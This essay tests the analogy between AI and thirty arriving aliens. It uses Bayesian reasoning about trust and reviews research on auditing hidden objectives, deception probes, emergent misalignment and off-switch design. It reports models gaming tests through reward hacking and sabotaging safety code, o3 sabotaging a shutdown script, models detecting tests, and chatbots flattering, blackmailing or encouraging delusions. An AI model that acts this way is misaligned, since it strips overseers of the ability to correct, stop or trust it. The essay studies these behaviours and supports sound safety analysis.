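Now suppose somebody devises a test that strategic aliens fail half the time. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the test.

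| What we observe | Chance if friendly | Chance if strategic | Chance of bad aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 99% | 98% | 19.8% |
| One test passed | 99% | 50% | 11% |
| Three independent tests passed | 97% | 12.5% | 3% |
| One test failed | 1% | 50% | 93% |

The aliens' record of good behaviour is nearly perfect, but it lowers our suspicion by less than a fifth of a percentage point, because strategic aliens would have produced almost the same record. We would need about 67 independent records like it to learn as much as we would from one passed test. A test is informative only to the extent that friendly and hostile aliens would respond to it differently.

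Independence between the tests is a strong assumption. If half of the strategic aliens pass the first test because they are good at spotting tests, they will pass the second and third as well, and the figure will stay at about 11%.

The example assumes that all aliens with bad aims are patient, but Yoder notes that in models of this kind the greediest states don't wait. If half of the aliens with bad aims were hasty and had only a 10% chance of behaving well, a good record would lower the probability of bad aims from 20% to 12%. Good behaviour is therefore decent evidence against clumsy or impatient aliens with bad aims, though there would probably be few of those among beings with an IQ of 300.

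A being can also pass every test without deceiving anyone. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares offers two theories of early humans. They may have really cared about passing on their genes, or they may have cared about other things, such as tasty food, that happened to help with this. Both theories predict that early humans would reproduce successfully, and only later developments such as birth control show which is right. Soares thinks the helpfulness an AI learns in training is likewise "not evidence either way" about what it would do with more power.

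Soares recommends looking at cases where the theories make different predictions. One is a chatbot that encourages a user's psychotic beliefs, even though it gives the right answer when asked what it should do in that situation. Soares counts such failures as evidence that AI has drives nobody wanted. But by Bayes' rule, if a failure in such a case raises the probability of bad aims, a success must lower it, as in the table. So when developers fix these failures, Soares should become a little less worried, unless he has reason to think the fixes only hide the problem. He suspects they do, and says current methods just cover it up.

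### Tests that would tell the aliens apart

The aliens could promise never to seek political power. Yoder describes this kind of commitment as tying one's hands. Honest parties lose nothing by making it, because they intended to keep their word anyway. It deters dishonest parties only if someone will punish them for breaking it, and hostile aliens would wait to break their promise until nobody could punish them.

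A better commitment would take away what hostile aliens hope to gain. For example, the thirty could agree to live in thirty different countries, own nothing and let their hosts read all their messages. This would make a conspiracy much harder, but it would also leave friendly aliens lonely and at the mercy of thirty governments. Yoder finds that most ways for states to show peaceful intentions have this drawback. A country that disarms to reassure one neighbour is also less safe from the others, so even peaceful countries hesitate. Similarly, the aliens might refuse our terms out of fear, even if they were friendly.

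Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful. He argues that risky gestures can reassure the other side if trustworthy parties will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and asked for nothing in return. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have done that. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model, which strongly supported its predictions about the direction in which such signals work. But the aliens would be the rising side, whereas Gorbachev led a country in decline, which had little to gain by biding its time.

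Even a good deed that requires sacrifice can be hard to interpret. If the aliens wiped out malaria, they might have done it because they care about children, want prestige or dislike mosquitoes. Yoder thinks this ambiguity generally makes reassurance harder, because a state that cooperates on one issue may not care about the issues that matter most to other states.

Humans could also give the aliens less reason to pretend. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, suggests that declining states adopt limited containment, short of war, towards a rising one. A hostile state has less reason to fake good behaviour if it won't gain complete freedom by doing so. *The Uncertainty of Decline* adds a nearly opposite method, in which the declining state removes its constraints in one region and watches what the rising state does there. The equivalent for the aliens might be to let them run a small island,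 but they would know why they had been given it and might run it well even if they were hostile.

The best test is one that its subjects don't recognise. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries to see whether staff would contact the owner. Staff did so more often when the wallet contained money. This is good evidence about honesty because the staff didn't know they were being studied. The aliens would probably suspect that any chance to misbehave was a test, so they would behave well everywhere. That would make people safer, but only while the aliens still had something to lose by being caught.

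The thirty would find disagreement among themselves harder to manage. They may not all want the same things, and any of them could reveal a plot. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all thirty keep quiet for ten years is 0.99^300, or about 5%. One alien could also point out problems in another's proposal that humans might miss. Relying on disagreement fails if all thirty have the same aims, or if they are loyal enough to each other that none would reveal a plot.

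People could also trust the aliens with small things first and larger things later, as banks do with borrowers. How well this works depends on how quickly people raise the stakes. Suppose hostile aliens can steal what people have entrusted to them only once, and that each year there is a 10% chance that something ends the arrangement before they steal anything. They then gain by waiting a year only if the amount they could steal grows by more than about 11%, since 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. If it grows more slowly, they do best to steal straight away, while there is little to take. But an invention that made the aliens suddenly indispensable could increase the amount by far more than 11% in a year, whatever schedule people had planned.

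### Trusting plumbers and surgeons

You could object that these standards are too high. We let surgeons operate on us after a ten-minute conversation, without testing what they ultimately want. If a good record is such weak evidence, we shouldn't trust anyone.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), agrees that ordinary trust is risky. She describes it as letting others look after something you care about, with some discretion over how. This makes you vulnerable to "disguised ill will", because a plumber or surgeon who deliberately does a bad job can pass it off as an honest mistake, keep your trust and harm you again.

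An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) replies that such cases don't really involve trust. When Baier relies on her plumber, she knows that if he sabotages her pipes she can complain, warn her neighbours and hire someone else. People who see a doctor rely on the system that awarded her degree. Similar safeguards support most of our dealings with strangers. We also know a lot about what people generally want, because there are billions of them and we are people ourselves.

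These safeguards work much better when somebody else is as capable as the person we are relying on. Around 2000, a Boston firm asked its employee Harry Markopolos to design a product that could compete with Bernard Madoff's investment fund. Markopolos tried to work out how Madoff earned such steady returns and concluded that they were impossible. Madoff's clients had seen years of good results and had always got their money when they asked for it. Markopolos detected the fraud because he was a rival who understood the mathematics, although regulators ignored his warnings for years and the fraud lasted until 2008. No human could check a plan that only an alien can follow, which is another reason to hope that the aliens disagree with one another.

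Baier points out that contracts are for people of roughly equal power, and that much trust is between people of unequal power. Infants trust their parents, although they can't check what their parents do or punish them for it. This usually turns out well because most parents love their children, so what is good for the child is also good for the parents. Baier thinks a shared good of this kind is the best reason for confidence in someone's care.

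It could be reasonable to trust much more powerful aliens if their welfare depended on ours. But the aliens might come to need us less each year, whereas an infant gains power as it grows. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, connect trust with a willingness to remain within another's power. A patient who stops trusting a surgeon can usually go to a different one, but if the aliens became powerful enough, we would remain within their power whether we were willing or not.

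### Looking inside an AI

An AI's developers can study it in ways that nobody could study an alien. They have the data they trained it on. They can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can also copy it and run the copies as often as they like.

Training data shows what the developers rewarded, but the same data can fit several aims. Soares gives the example of a chatbot rewarded in training when users gave it a thumbs up. If none of those users were at risk of psychosis, the data can't show whether the chatbot learned to help people or to flatter them.

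Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from the automated grader used in training by exploiting its supposed quirks, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's internals found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

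Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried something similar on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

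Using ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used a third AI to write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools for examining the models' internals did less well, raising the average success rate on some of the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

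The results also depended on what information the investigator had. In ordinary conversation, it identified a hidden behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 attempts and the deference in 41.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than those that had learned it from examples. The higher success rates may therefore not carry over to aims that a model picks up by accident, since nobody writes documents describing those.

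You can't simply put the 58% into Bayes' rule. If the investigator never accused an innocent model, passing the investigation would lower the chance that a model has bad aims from 20% to about 9.5%. But an investigator that has to make ten guesses will make ten about an innocent model too. Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates cover only models that had something to hide, so they don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse an innocent one.

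In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations, to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat. This test is far more informative than any available for the aliens, but the researchers didn't consider it good enough to be a robust defence. Because it detects deception rather than bad aims, it would also miss a model that had strange aims but no reason yet to lie about them.

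Copies of a model are most useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dreadful in one conversation out of every thousand. Developers would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 conversations, but a 95% chance in 3,000. They can run 3,000 conversations in an afternoon and give each copy a different opportunity to misbehave, whereas people could observe the aliens in only one sequence of events. However, models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model that detects this in the first conversation may well detect it in the other 2,999.

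## Whether AI resembles an arriving alien

The third premise of the short argument, which connects the aliens to AI, is that nobody knows what an AI with an IQ of 300 would be like. This is true in that nobody can say in detail what such an AI would want, but we know more about it than about thirty aliens on a ship. Companies on Earth will probably build it, and if they keep to their current methods, they will train it on an enormous amount of human writing. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says he likes to compare AI to a second intelligent species when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. But he considers the alien version far from conclusive, partly because "we get to build the aliens in question".

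These are the main differences, assuming that companies go on building AI roughly as they do now:

| Feature | Arriving aliens | AI | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolved elsewhere | Companies build it here | Lowers it |
| Training on human writing | None before landing | Trillions of words | Mostly lowers it |
| Ability to modify it | Nobody can rewrite an alien's mind | Developers can retrain it | Lowers it, if they know what to change |
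| Ability to switch it off | Police could arrest all thirty | Its operator can stop the program | Lowers it at first, less so later |
| Ownership | Nobody owns them | Companies and governments own it | Could do either |
| Copying | Numbers double every 35 years | As many copies as the hardware can run | Raises it |
| Speed | Nothing suggests they think faster than we do | Much faster at many tasks | Raises it |
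| Pace of arrival | All on one day | One version after another | Lowers it, unless progress is sudden |
| Dependence on our infrastructure | Food and shelter | Chips, electricity and data centres | Lowers it until machines can run these themselves |

Copying and speed don't hurt the argument, since Dynomight made the aliens weak on purpose. The rows that lower concern might.

### Aliens or descendants

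The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks the alien comparison misdescribes our relationship to AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says we evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting our descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

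By "genes", Hanson means whatever in you codes for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been in our culture, not our DNA. We are now giving AIs our culture, including our art, law, friendship and laughter, and they will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help build. He compares people who worry about AI to someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth in case those in space eventually attack those at home.

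*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier, similar thing helped to cause, so a novel can be a descendant of its author. One reader replied that AIs don't think like us or have brains or bodies like ours, so they "might as well be alien invaders".

Calling AIs our "descendants" doesn't settle much. Hanson says descendants deserve more indulgence the more they inherit from us and the less they harm our other descendants. An AI that threatened our grandchildren would do badly on the second criterion. So we would need to know how AI will behave before deciding how indulgent to be, and the spaceship story leaves that open.

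Hanson's factual claim is more useful, because AI inherits a great deal from us, while the aliens inherit nothing. But in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. Many people work for companies whose aims they don't share.

### Shaping a mind directly

Grace Kind, who wrote *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, considers the alien analogy flawed because people will have chances to shape AI that they would never have with an alien civilisation. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued this in detail in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a much more pessimistic writer.

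A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software measures the network's error L on a task and works out how L would change if each weight w were slightly higher. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The small number η sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and nobody could do anything like it to an alien or a child. Parents can reward, punish and explain, but they can't adjust the connections in a child's brain one by one.

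Belrose and Pope conclude that a secret plot wouldn't survive training, because gradient descent would tend to repurpose any parts of a network that were planning a murder instead of helping with its task. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* disputes their optimism. Children are born inclined to want much of what their parents want, so parents can leave a lot unsaid. An AI's developers have to choose a safe target and then get a system that pursues the target itself, rather than one that merely went along with it in training.

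The formula shows where the two sides disagree. Scheming that wastes capacity raises L slightly, so training will tend to remove it. But if a scheming model scores exactly as well as an honest one, the formula does not favour the honest one. Developers control the weights very finely but can shape the aims only through the scores, which is still far more influence than anyone would have over the aliens.

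### Ice cream and birth control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scoring a system's behaviour is a poor way to choose its aims. Their example is human evolution, which Soares also used in his podcast interview. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was useful when food was scarce. Their descendants invented birth control, ice cream and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be obedient to end up with its own "sucralose version of subservience" that nobody chose or could have predicted.

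In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call evolution a bad analogy for AI training. They founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, so they have an interest in the answer. Evolution can act only on the genome, which contains far less information than the brain. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 15,000 for every bit. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a model, so they think it is more like the learning a brain does during its lifetime. For example, a person raised in a culture where everybody thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

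Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related point about our ancestors' sudden leap in ability. Each generation of animals goes through billions of learning steps and loses the results when it dies, while evolution only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if a past case counts only when the same mechanism is at work, as Pope requires, we would have to throw out most arguments from past cases.

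The difference in precision makes evolution a weak guide to how far an AI's aims will stray, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out that the people who invented birth control understood what leads to having descendants but cared about something else. An AI could likewise know exactly what its developers wanted but care about something that used to coincide with it. The moneylending example also has exceptions. S.K., who annotated the Mechanize essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that cultures have been much less successful at preventing sex outside marriage.

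*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by evolution's own measure, because our intelligence made us more numerous instead of extinct. The current population of more than 8 billion supports this. But it is still early to conclude that we have succeeded, because about two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population steady, and reliable contraception has been common only since the 1960s.

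In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson objects that the argument proves too much, because if training and selection reveal nothing about what a mind will want later, our distant descendants could also want anything. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone called Katja suggests to him that human values have a stable core because we are a particular kind of animal, and he answers that anthropology shows how varied our values can be. A reader of his review argued by analogy that random changes to a blueprint will ruin an engine, but a competent engineer who wants it to run can change it safely. That seems right, so we have to ask how competent developers are at engineering an AI's character.

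### What insecure code did to a chatbot

Recent experiments suggest that developers can change a model's character without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

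Training on the same insecure code did no such damage when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became willing to cooperate with criminals and lie about its goals. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but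 most of the other bad behavior did not develop.

Both sides can use these results. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that nobody wanted a model that praised tyranny, and that Betley's team didn't expect one. But the model's character is familiar from human writing, which is full of people who are dishonest in one matter and nasty in others. The model apparently learned from that writing that these traits go together. Researchers at OpenAI also found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could undo the damage, which nobody could expect with an alien.

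Barnett and colleagues make the same point about the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of "alien drives", which include chatbots blackmailing and flattering people and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say all of this behavior is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a human being. S.K. disagrees about some cases, because hardly any human who was told not to avoid politically incorrect claims would pretend to be a mechanical Hitler. GPT-4o also developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which has less precedent in human history.

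AI's failures are partly recognisable, which weakens the claim that we know nothing about it. This isn't much comfort, because the most dangerous beings we know of are people. Barnett and colleagues say that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. But many of us would be concerned if thirty randomly chosen humans acquired an IQ of 300.

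### Alien concepts in good English

A system can also write perfect English without meaning what we would mean by it. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a town where people have started to die younger. An AI goes through the medical records, weather reports and traffic data and finds the cause, which involves some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We have no category or word for what these have in common.

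This matters for safety because people write rules in human concepts. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. An AI without our concept of harm couldn't follow it as written. The philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever think we could often get around this by finding one of the AI's concepts that does a similar job, or by learning to use its concepts ourselves. They conclude that current systems are "fundamentally different, but not alien". People built these systems for tasks that people find useful, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, and the systems perform them with networks somewhat like those in our brains.

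Geoffrey Hinton also compares AI systems to alien beings, but for a different reason. He argued in interviews in 2023 that digital minds can share knowledge in a way that biological ones can't. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, which is slow. Because his comparison is based on how these systems learn, it applies just as well to systems trained on human writing.

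### Copies

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run another copy. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* describes an alien mind in a data center that makes ten thousand copies of itself, each thinking ten times faster than a human. In one day, the copies would do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years. They wouldn't make 274 years of progress, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones or for experiments.

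Copying also removes the safeguard of disagreement. Thirty aliens acting independently, each with a 1% chance of leaking a plot each year, would have only about a 5% chance of keeping it secret for ten years. Thirty copies that always made the same choice would act as one, so their chance would be 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Real copies fall between these cases because they work on different tasks and see different things. A reader of Carlsmith's essay about Hanson argues that AIs needn't unite. Smart people could in theory band together against everyone else, but they have little in common and don't try. This is a good reason not to count all AIs as one side, although copies of a single model have much more in common than smart people do.

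### One try or many

AI arrives in successive versions, unlike the alien ship, which lands on a single day. Barnett and colleagues consider this difference decisive, because engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. They say OpenAI did the same from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and its models became far more controllable without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

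Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixing problems as they appear works only while the AI is too weak to defeat humanity. Once it could kill everyone, the fixes would have to work the first time. They answer the suggestion that slow progress would help by telling a story about people who enslave young dragons. In the story, the dragons eventually act together and roast their owners, however slowly they grow up.

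Barnett and colleagues object that there is no sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut off like a tool, but it couldn't take over the world, and AIs will spend time in that middle range too. People could observe them there and correct their faults. This is a strong reply to the dragon analogy if the faults are visible. Flattery and cheating are visible, and developers can work on them. But a system that was biding its time would look like a success, just as the double agent Garbo looked to the Germans like one of their best spies.

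So gradual arrival helps most with honest mistakes. Unlike the spaceship scenario, it also gives people a series of weaker systems to study. If progress takes decades, that opportunity is worth a lot.

### Turning it off

One commenter in the frontpage thread rejected the comparison because a computer program, unlike an alien, can be "easily terminated". A few police officers could stop thirty weak aliens too, but killing the aliens would be murder, while stopping a program is for now an ordinary business decision. People should therefore be more willing to stop a program.

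They may still not want to. Another commenter replied that OpenAI couldn't even get rid of GPT-4o, which it restored in August 2025 after users complained. But OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so its popularity delayed its removal by about six months.

A more serious reply in the thread is that people are building AI into systems they can't do without, such as the electricity supply, so anyone who shuts it off will have to decide how much economic damage to accept. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The fault was in one company's software, and most of the computers were working again within days. A government that had run its hospitals and power grid on AI for ten years might delay shutting it off until officials were sure something was wrong.

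AI also depends on people, because it needs chip factories, power stations and cables. One reader thought a collapse of society would end AI within months, but someone replied that nine-tenths of humanity would probably be dead by then too. Collapse is therefore useless as a way to shut AI down, but an AI would still be foolish to destroy us before robots could maintain the power stations in our place.

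Whoever holds the switch also has to know when to use it. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Some models have no single switch, because once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of strangers can keep copies that the company can't recall.

There is some evidence that models can interfere with a shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave several models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. It needn't have wished to survive, because a model that has learned to finish tasks has a reason to stay on, like Russell's coffee robot. The researchers could still have closed the program themselves.

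Russell and three colleagues looked for a design that would leave the switch alone. Their paper *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies a robot that wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing 10. Going ahead without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets an owner who knows which case it is decide, the good plans go ahead and the bad ones don't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch working.

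Owners make mistakes, though. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

which beats 2 only when e is below 40%. A robot that was more confident in its plan would put up with fewer mistakes from us, and a mind with an IQ of 300 might have good grounds for confidence. The result also assumes that the robot wants its owner to do well, which is the thing in doubt.

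Another reply in the thread is that a 300-IQ alien would outmanoeuvre you long before you thought of turning it off. This is probably true of a system that capable and hostile, but it doesn't apply to the weaker versions that come first. The off switch is therefore a good reason to worry less about the next few models, but not to stop worrying about an AI that matches the aliens.

### What the alien image leaves out

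The comparison may also affect how we treat AI. Hanson thinks that talk of very different and capable AIs triggers a general fear of outsiders, and he says "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong as words for the result.

Carlsmith takes the charge seriously but rejects much of it. He argues that some differences deserve fear. If Bob differs from you in that he likes murder, you may reasonably try to keep him from power without being a bigot. Hanson also argues that we should be no more afraid of AIs than of future humans, whose values will drift far from ours anyway. Carlsmith answers that if future humans' values would horrify us even after careful thought, we have a reason to worry about future humans too, not a reason to worry less about AI.

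Carlsmith's first essay is more sympathetic to the complaint. He says people who discuss AI risk mostly treat AI as a tool or a competitor, and he wishes they left more room for seeing it as a fellow creature. He describes the film *My Octopus Teacher*, in which Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day until she rides on his hand. Foster had little to fear from her, so Carlsmith also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if he were with "people wearing bear costumes".

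Carlsmith thinks AI will seem human on the surface because developers train it to resemble us. He wants people to be careful and to stay curious about what is underneath. These two aims conflict when someone has to decide whether to let an AI out of its test environment.

The spaceship story is gentler than most stories about aliens because nobody in it is hostile, but it covers only what the aliens might do to us. Thirty unarmed strangers among eight billion armed humans would have plenty to worry about too, and as the earlier arithmetic about the guarded compound suggested, treating them badly would give them less to lose by seizing power.

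Stories about AI may directly affect how AI behaves, because developers train models on them. An arriving alien would not have been shaped by human stories in this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. These were answers to test questions from models much weaker than today's best, so it would be rash to blame fiction for real AI incidents on this evidence.

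### What happens to the premises

None of these differences affects the first premise, which is about aliens, or the second, which is about whether very capable AI could arrive. Training on human writing, direct control of the weights and gradual arrival weaken the third premise, because they give us evidence about what AI will be like and some influence over it. They weaken it less if the AI that matches the aliens comes from a new method, as LeCun expects, although Belrose and Pope's argument would still apply to any system whose weights developers could adjust.

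The off switch and AI's need for our power stations don't affect the third premise, but they weaken the inference from ignorance to concern, because not knowing what something wants is less worrying if you can stop it. Ownership could strengthen or weaken that inference, depending on who the owner is. AI's speed and the fact that it can be copied strengthen it.

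## Other versions of the analogy and their use in public debate

Prominent scientists had been using aliens in arguments about AI for more than a decade before Dynomight did.

### A message from a superior civilisation

In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about AI in the *Independent*, prompted by a Johnny Depp film about a mind inside a computer. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, asks what we would do if "a superior alien civilisation" told us it would arrive in a few decades. They thought we probably wouldn't just ask it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on, but that people were treating AI more or less this way. HackerNoon cites another version of the article, titled "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines".

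The writer Sam Harris brought the idea to a much larger audience in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, and credited it to Russell. In his version, the aliens say they will arrive in fifty years and tell us to get ready. He says we would count down the months until they landed, with more urgency than we feel about AI.

In Russell's own version, from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the aliens send an email that reads, as quoted by TIME, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." They get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of office and will respond when it returns.

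These are three versions of one analogy, and Russell contributed to each. None specifies what the aliens want, although the phrase "be warned" suggests that they may not be friendly.

### Hinton's aliens

Geoffrey Hinton has probably compared AI to aliens more often than anyone. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) quotes him as saying it is as if aliens had landed and we hadn't quite noticed "because they speak very good English". This version has no warning time, since the aliens are already here.

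In a later interview he made the aliens hostile, arguing that we should be as concerned as if we had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope, according to a summary in the newsletter keenon. By September 2026 he had dropped the ships from the analogy. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* quotes him as saying "We're making alien beings", and that people who do this shouldn't think only about how intelligent to make them. Soon afterwards he also spoke to the *Guardian* about creating beings of another species, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

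Hinton's preferred solution works only if we have some say in what these beings are like. In a Toronto talk reported by BetaKit, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts so that it would care more about us than about itself. His example is a baby getting its way with a much more intelligent mother.

He also likes to compare today's AI to a tiger cub. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of a public interview, he says the cub is cuddly now but its owner should worry about what happens when it grows up. This comparison assumes more than the spaceship does, because people already know what a grown tiger can do to its owner but not what Dynomight's aliens will do.

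### Amodei's country

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replaces the aliens with people. He imagines that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and can think ten times as fast as the rest of us. Amodei asks the reader to play the national security adviser of a major state, who has to decide what to worry about.

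Amodei says the analogy isn't perfect because the geniuses' motives could be anything from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". He thinks the risk depends only partly on those motives, because someone else might direct the geniuses, or they might disrupt the world economy while behaving peacefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage as one of his main warnings, along with his view that AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away.

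Dario Amodei had already used the phrase "country of geniuses" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where it described AI systems in a data centre that would help to cure most diseases. The same image can therefore support hope or alarm, depending on which question readers are asked about it.

| Version | Numbers | Technology | Warning time | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | A civilisation | Superior | A few decades | Unknown |
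| Harris, 2016 | Enough to fill a mothership | Superior | 50 years | Unknown |
| Russell, 2019 | A civilisation | Superior | 30–50 years | Unknown, perhaps ominous |
| Hinton's landing, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Hinton's fleet | A fleet | Warships | Until it arrives | Conquest |
| Amodei, 2026 | 50 million | Ours, plus great speed | About a year | Anything |
| Dynomight, 2025 | 30 | Nothing new | The ship is on its way | Unknown |

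### Taking away the intelligence

Most of the worry about Dynomight's ship goes away if its passengers are no smarter than bright humans, but in some other versions of the analogy, much of the worry remains.

A civilisation that could cross interstellar space would be alarming because of its machines, even if its members were no cleverer than us. Someone can therefore be terrified of Hinton's alien fleet and reasonably feel no fear of AI, which has no fleet.

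Amodei's country of geniuses does better, because most of the fear it raises comes from the genius. If 50 million people of ordinary ability appeared overnight, they would be like a second South Korea, which would create years of diplomatic work but wouldn't threaten civilisation. Some of the fear does come from the numbers and the speed. Fifty million people who think at ten times our pace do as much thinking in two seconds as thirty aliens at our pace do in a year. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* also relies on an enormous speed advantage.

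Amodei may well be right that AI will come in vast numbers, but a reader who doubts there will be enough chips to run 50 million geniuses has a reason to reject his scenario that doesn't apply to Dynomight's.

### Arguing with someone who thinks there is plenty of time

The message from space is a reply to people who accept that superhuman AI is coming but think it is too far off to matter. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

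The message works well against this attitude. The time we can safely wait is the time until the aliens arrive minus the time we need to prepare. If they arrive in 30 years and learning to live with them takes 25, we have five years to spare, but if it takes 35, we are already late. Nobody knows how long the preparation would take, so a distant arrival date alone isn't much comfort.

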